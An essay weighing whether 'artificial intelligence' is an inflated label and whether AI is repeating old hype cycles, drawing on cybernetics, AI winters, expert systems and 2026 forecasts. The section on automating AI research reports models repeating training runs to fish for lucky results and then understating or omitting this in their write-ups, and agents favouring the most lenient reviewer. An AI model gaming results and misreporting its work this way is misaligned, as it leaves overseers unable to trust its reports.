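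Bender's best example suggests that conversation, rather than the label, creates the illusion of a mind. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a simple program that turned a user's statements back into questions, as some psychotherapists do. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender explains that people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, and cannot easily stop when a machine produces the words. On this explanation, the label spreads the illusion to products that do not converse.

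Investors have sometimes funded this kind of work without the label "artificial intelligence." In December 2012 the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned their company, DNNresearch, which had no product and a website that showed only its name. Bender and Hanna describe the auction as the start of the deep learning boom. Google paid $44 million for a company named after deep neural networks because of one paper. But the four bidders were experts, and a catchy name probably matters more to people who cannot understand the paper.

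The cybernetics craze is harder for the critics to explain, because Wiener's word attracted magazine covers and foundation money without containing "intelligence". In *Giant Brains* (1949), Edmund Berkeley told readers how to build a thinking machine called Simon from two light bulbs, some relays and two homemade paper tape readers. He counted it as thinking because it could store information, move it about and control the order of its operations. Haigh points out in *Communications of the ACM* that the founders of AI claimed less than this, reserving the idea of machine thought for difficult things such as learning and using language. The new name therefore came with a partial retreat from the claims of the 1940s.

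A critic could answer that calling a computer a "brain" exaggerates its abilities just as much as calling it "intelligent" does. That would preserve a broader version of the claim, that any comparison between machines and minds raises expectations. But Haigh also describes plenty of hype that made no such comparison. In the years after 1959, consultants and computer makers promoted the "totally integrated management information system", which was supposed to give every manager all of a firm's information instantly.

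Whether people overestimate machines depends partly on what the machines can do, and the origin of a word cannot settle that. Lovely would rather ask what AI can do and how quickly that is changing. He notes, for example, that by February 2026 Anthropic was reporting a score slightly above the human score on a test of everyday computer use. A hostile blog review, *"The AI Con" Con*, criticizes Bender and Hanna for describing the AI of 2020.

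Haigh himself tested ChatGPT on six variants of a famous probability puzzle in which a game show contestant should switch doors. Switching was useless in all six variants, but ChatGPT advised it every time. This was good evidence about the version of ChatGPT he used, whatever its makers called it, but it doesn't show how later models would perform.

### Would another name help?

Sublation Magazine's *What's in a Name?* proposes replacing "artificial intelligence" with the older name "cybernetics". It argues that the older name directs attention to control and decisions rather than consciousness. The name also avoids the question of whether a machine has a mind, according to the essay, since a thermostat regulates temperature without anyone supposing that it thinks. Finally, the essay argues that "feedback" describes the training of a neural network more accurately than "learning" does.

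The first two reasons assume that the name "cybernetics" would keep people modest, but it did not when they used it. Wiener's remarks about psychotic computers were not modest, and the loose definitions of cybernetics had the same fault that Bender finds in AI.

The third reason is better, because training does work by feedback. The network produces an answer, an algorithm measures the error, and small changes to the connections reduce it. But the network retains these changes, while a thermostat works the same way however many times it has corrected the temperature. The word "learning" at least marks this difference, whereas "feedback" covers both kinds of machine.

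Newell and Simon's term, "complex information processing", sounds much duller than "artificial intelligence". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell once wondered what the world would be like if the field had taken that name, but Heimann, in *Is AI intrinsically hyped?* (2022), doubts that it would have been any less hyped. He says Newell and Simon believed that thinking literally was information processing, so for them the plain name already expressed their full ambition. Simon's own claims support Heimann's view. Simon told his students in early 1956 that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas, and in 1960 he predicted that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation.

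So a dull name did not restrain the men who preferred it. Heimann's argument is less useful for judging how the public would have reacted, which is what most critics of the label care about. Newspapers might well have lost interest in "complex information processing", or they might have kept writing about electronic brains, as they had before 1955.

Bender and Hanna suggest "automation" instead, and sort what companies sell as AI into five kinds: making decisions, classifying, recommending, converting between forms (as in transcription and translation), and generating text or images. "Automation" has a history of exaggeration too, as Wiener's forecasts of ruin show. But they mainly want people to say exactly which task a machine is taking over, and that advice largely holds whichever word is used. They accept, for example, that image processing can help radiologists by showing which parts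 of a scan need the closest look. A hospital can check such a tool against its own past scans, whether or not the supplier calls it AI.

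## The argument that AI is repeating an old cycle of hype

Other sceptics care less about the field's name than about its record. They see a hype cycle, in which expectations of a technology repeatedly rise too high and then collapse, and they think AI is going through another one. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. In the 1950s enthusiasts oversold cybernetics, which then faded.
2. Enthusiasts have oversold AI before, and funding and interest collapsed in what people call an "AI winter".
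3. Today's claims for AI sound like the old ones.
4. Another collapse is therefore likely.

Many writers show only that today's claims sound like earlier ones, and leave readers to infer that a collapse will follow. Writers also differ on how the cycle ends. The engineer Michael Noll, writing on William Dutton's website (2025), compares chatbots with the digital computers of around 1960, whose promoters said they would replace human workers. Noll recalls that fear and hype surged and then subsided, and computers became part of the service economy. If AI follows the same course, the excitement will end because people have become used to the technology.

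### The perceptron of 1958

In 1958 *The New York Times* ran a short report about the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed with military money. The US Navy expected it to lead to machines that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce and "be conscious of" their own existence. A 2024 article in *The Conversation* opens with this story and argues that people now make similar claims for systems like ChatGPT.

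The article describes a repeating cycle of AI booms and winters. Minsky and others promised a machine with average human intelligence by the mid to late 1970s, and a winter followed in 1974. A new boom began around 1980 and ended in another winter in 1987. Then in 2023 a Microsoft paper described GPT-4 as "strikingly close to human-level performance", although chatbots still struggled with sarcasm and an image recognition system could mistake an overturned school bus for a snowplough. The writer says only that history "often rhymes" and doesn't predict a third winter.

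The perceptron fits this argument poorly because its basic idea turned out to be right. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024), it had a 400-pixel camera, eight outputs and 512 adjustable connection strengths, or weights. But it had only one layer of weights, which limited what it could learn.

Suppose a one-layer machine must output yes only when exactly one of two lights is on. It gives each light a weight and outputs yes if the weights of the lit lights add up to more than a threshold. If each light's weight is enough on its own, the two together also pass the threshold, so the machine wrongly outputs yes when both are on. Extra layers remove this limit, but researchers then need a way to work out which of the many weights caused an error. Backpropagation, a method for doing this, became well known only in 1986.

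The Conversation itself describes today's neural networks as software versions of the perceptron with many more layers and connections. Computers now talk, write and recognise images, and some robots walk. The Navy was right to expect these abilities, though they came decades later than it predicted. They don't show that it was right about consciousness.

The article also blames the 1974 winter on the perceived failure of Rosenblatt's perceptron. That is hard to believe, because the leading AI laboratories had by then committed to symbolic AI, and their funding did not depend on the perceptron.

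### Did AI collapse in the 1970s?

Haigh (2023), in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, disputes the usual account of the first winter, in which British support for AI collapsed and funders elsewhere lost confidence after a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, and Haigh finds it unclear how an attack on one laboratory could have caused an international collapse. In the United States, worries about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War led Congress to stop the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose.

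Haigh then looked at membership figures for SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, computing's main professional society. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst years, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. SIGART had grown by about 23% a year since the report, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% in the nine years from 1969.

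Books show a similar pattern. During the 1970s, when AI was supposedly following cybernetics into decline, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in Google's collection of English texts, while the use of "cybernetics" and "automata" fell sharply.

Joining a society's special interest group is much easier than getting a grant or a job, so Haigh's figures are better evidence of interest than of money. He accepts that the famous laboratories may have suffered, and a summary of his interview with the podcast network TWiT calls this a funding "frost". Researchers at those laboratories gave many of the keynote speeches and wrote many of the memoirs, which may be why people remember those years as bad for the whole field.

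### The collapse that did happen

Haigh has no doubt that the later winter happened, and Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) traces it to expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The most famous was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into workable configurations. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related program saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Most companies could not afford a staff like that, and the market collapsed.

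Government programmes also did badly, and the Pentagon's research agency gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999, and by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the height of the boom. Even this winter was not worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea kept rising in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

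Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, had described such a collapse in 1984. His worst case for the next five years was that the military vehicles would fail, Japan would abandon its rival computing programme, every startup would go under and researchers would rename their projects. He called this unlikely, but Haigh says it was under way by the end of the decade. His warning was useful because he named particular products and programmes that had to work, and people could check whether they did.

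Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and both led to impressive prototypes, Turing Awards and startups with university connections. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. An investor could not have predicted from the early promises which technology would do better, but the cost of keeping an expert system up to date would have been a better clue.

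In *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, Vassilis Galanos of the University of Edinburgh rejects the talk of winters altogether, arguing that researchers kept working through the supposed winters but often called the work something else. In 1989, planners who wanted to extend the Pentagon's billion-dollar AI programme replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" in its goals. The 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation does not mention AI. The team behind ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, did not mention it either when they introduced the collection in 2009, although Hinton's victory in a contest based on ImageNet three years later helped bring neural networks back. Galanos suspects that talk of a new winter is more of a "rhetorical device" than a description of stagnation.

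This is a good argument that research continued, but a weaker one that nothing collapsed. Galanos also recounts that Hinton finished his doctorate just after the Lighthill report and could not find a job. In the late 1980s, companies closed and grants became scarce, which is a collapse for someone deciding whether to invest in AI or study it, whatever people called the work that survived.

### Timing, scope and label

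Claims for cybernetics failed in different ways. Automatic factories arrived later than Wiener predicted. The proposed universal science of animals, machines and societies was too broad in scope and never developed. The label "cybernetics" also faded, although engineers kept using feedback control.

AI's past forecasts are best described as mistimed. In 1960 Simon expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving abilities within ten years. But a delay is weak evidence that a technology will never arrive. Haigh points out that experts in those years were also too optimistic about computer graphics, databases and scientific computing, and that later work in all three fields surpassed the forecasts. He makes an exception for AI, because the methods of Simon's generation never delivered what Simon had promised. Recent progress came largely from neural networks, which that generation had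 pushed aside.

The older AI was also seriously limited in scope. Programs eventually mastered chess, but with techniques of little use for anything else. Neural networks have transferred much better from one task to another. In 2009 Hinton and two students applied them to speech transcription at Microsoft and within months matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. In his last column on the subject for Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that the AI surprises of the 2010s came "on the upside". People who adopted neural networks got working transcription, translation and image recognition, whereas social scientists who adopted cybernetics mostly got a vocabulary. The claim that the same methods can do every kind of intellectual work is much bigger and remains unsettled.

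AI has already lost its label once. After the expert systems market collapsed, companies sold the same kind of rule-based program as "business logic", and neural network researchers preferred the term "machine learning". In a few years, companies might again drop "AI" from their advertising while their customers use the programs more than ever. Counting uses of the phrase would then be a misleading way to judge whether AI had collapsed.

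### Forecasts and results in 2026

If people have been overestimating AI, their recent forecasts should mostly have been too high. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked forecasts against 18 months of results and found that most were too low, including several of his own.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
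| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
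| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months typically took between six and eighteen.

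The mathematics result surprised people most. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a smooth outside force can make them produce infinite speeds. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. At least half of the more than 1,000 AI researchers who answered the survey in December 2024 expected it to take about thirty years.

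Some other forecasts were closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast of 32% for a year later was therefore lower than what this group expected for 2025. The group's largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where it expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. The large errors were therefore still underestimates of AI progress, whereas hype would have produced overestimates.

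Some predictions were too high, or have not had time to come true. Todd expected the leading AI companies to be earning at a rate of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and now thinks that may be too high. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. The 2026 figures therefore do not support Wiener's prediction of mass unemployment.

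In mathematics, the argument about hype is that AI's solutions to hard problems do not prove the larger claims made for it. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls the solutions an achievement, "full stop", but notes that people chose the problems and supplied the earlier work on them. He is sceptical of those who conclude that AI will soon "solve physics" and cure cancer.

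In October, OpenAI released work on 372 mathematics problems, including a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n data points. The new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to just below 1, which saves much less than a billionth of the work on a billion data points. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) admits that the results, including this one, have little immediate use, but says people who harp on this misunderstand how mathematics eventually helps the rest of science.

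Aaronson (2026) is also impatient with people who keep changing the test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have treated an AI solution to a Millennium problem as a reason to panic. Now that it has happened, he says, some of them ask for something harder. Sceptics may have good reasons to ask for more, but they should say in advance what would be enough.

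### Where AI still falls short

Research on AI itself is one of the harder tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

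Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the extra time, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose results vary by chance, so that a lucky run would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning better saved versions of the model. Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. A company that relied on such reports would need people to check all of them, which removes much of the saving. Newer models that probably knew about the human method did better but did not match it.

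Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast. In another 2026 study, human experts rejected the papers that AI agents produced from open-ended research questions. According to R&D World, the agents' own reviews found many of the same faults, but the agents kept following unpromising ideas and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. AI can also fall short at ordinary office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks taken from Epoch's own work.

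However, people working with the models are getting faster. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the testing organisation METR describes a pilot in which it randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight.

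*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for this mixed record: agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and in much research it is not. A computer can check a proof or time a program, but it is much harder to judge automatically whether a research question was worth asking or whether to give up on an approach. The results in mathematics are therefore weaker evidence of AI's abilities as a general researcher than the headlines suggest, but they are also far beyond what anyone would expect from the comparison with the perceptron.

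### What old hype can predict

Promoters exaggerated what the perceptron and expert systems could do, but they also exaggerated what computers in general could do, and computers succeeded. If promoters made extravagant claims for nine in ten technologies that fail and nine in ten that succeed, we could not use such claims to tell the two groups apart. The real proportions are unknown. The resemblance between old and new claims can predict failure only if failures attract noticeably more hype than successes, and the comparison with the perceptron does not show that they do.

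The list of past collapses is also short. Haigh argues that AI has had only one real winter. Cybernetics counts as a second only if we group it with AI, though it was a different field with different methods and sponsors. Governments provided most of the funding for older AI, while investors and paying customers now support the field. Congress could not cut off that money with a single vote, as it did for the laboratories of the 1970s, but investors could still cut it off if they became frightened.

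Old hype is a better guide to how people behave. It gives good reason to expect that whatever a company announces will take longer than promised, and to ask who gains from the announcement. It also suggests that many investors will lose money, even if the technology succeeds. Haigh gives two examples. American railways transformed the country, but only after investors had paid for far too many of them. The network equipment maker Cisco was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By the time Haigh wrote, its sales and profits were higher than in 2000, but it was no longer among the fifty most valuable companies.

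Anyone who expects a collapse now could name what would have to go wrong, as McDermott did in 1984. For example, AI companies' revenue might stop growing before it covers their spending on computers, or new models might keep failing Epoch AI's research test for several years.
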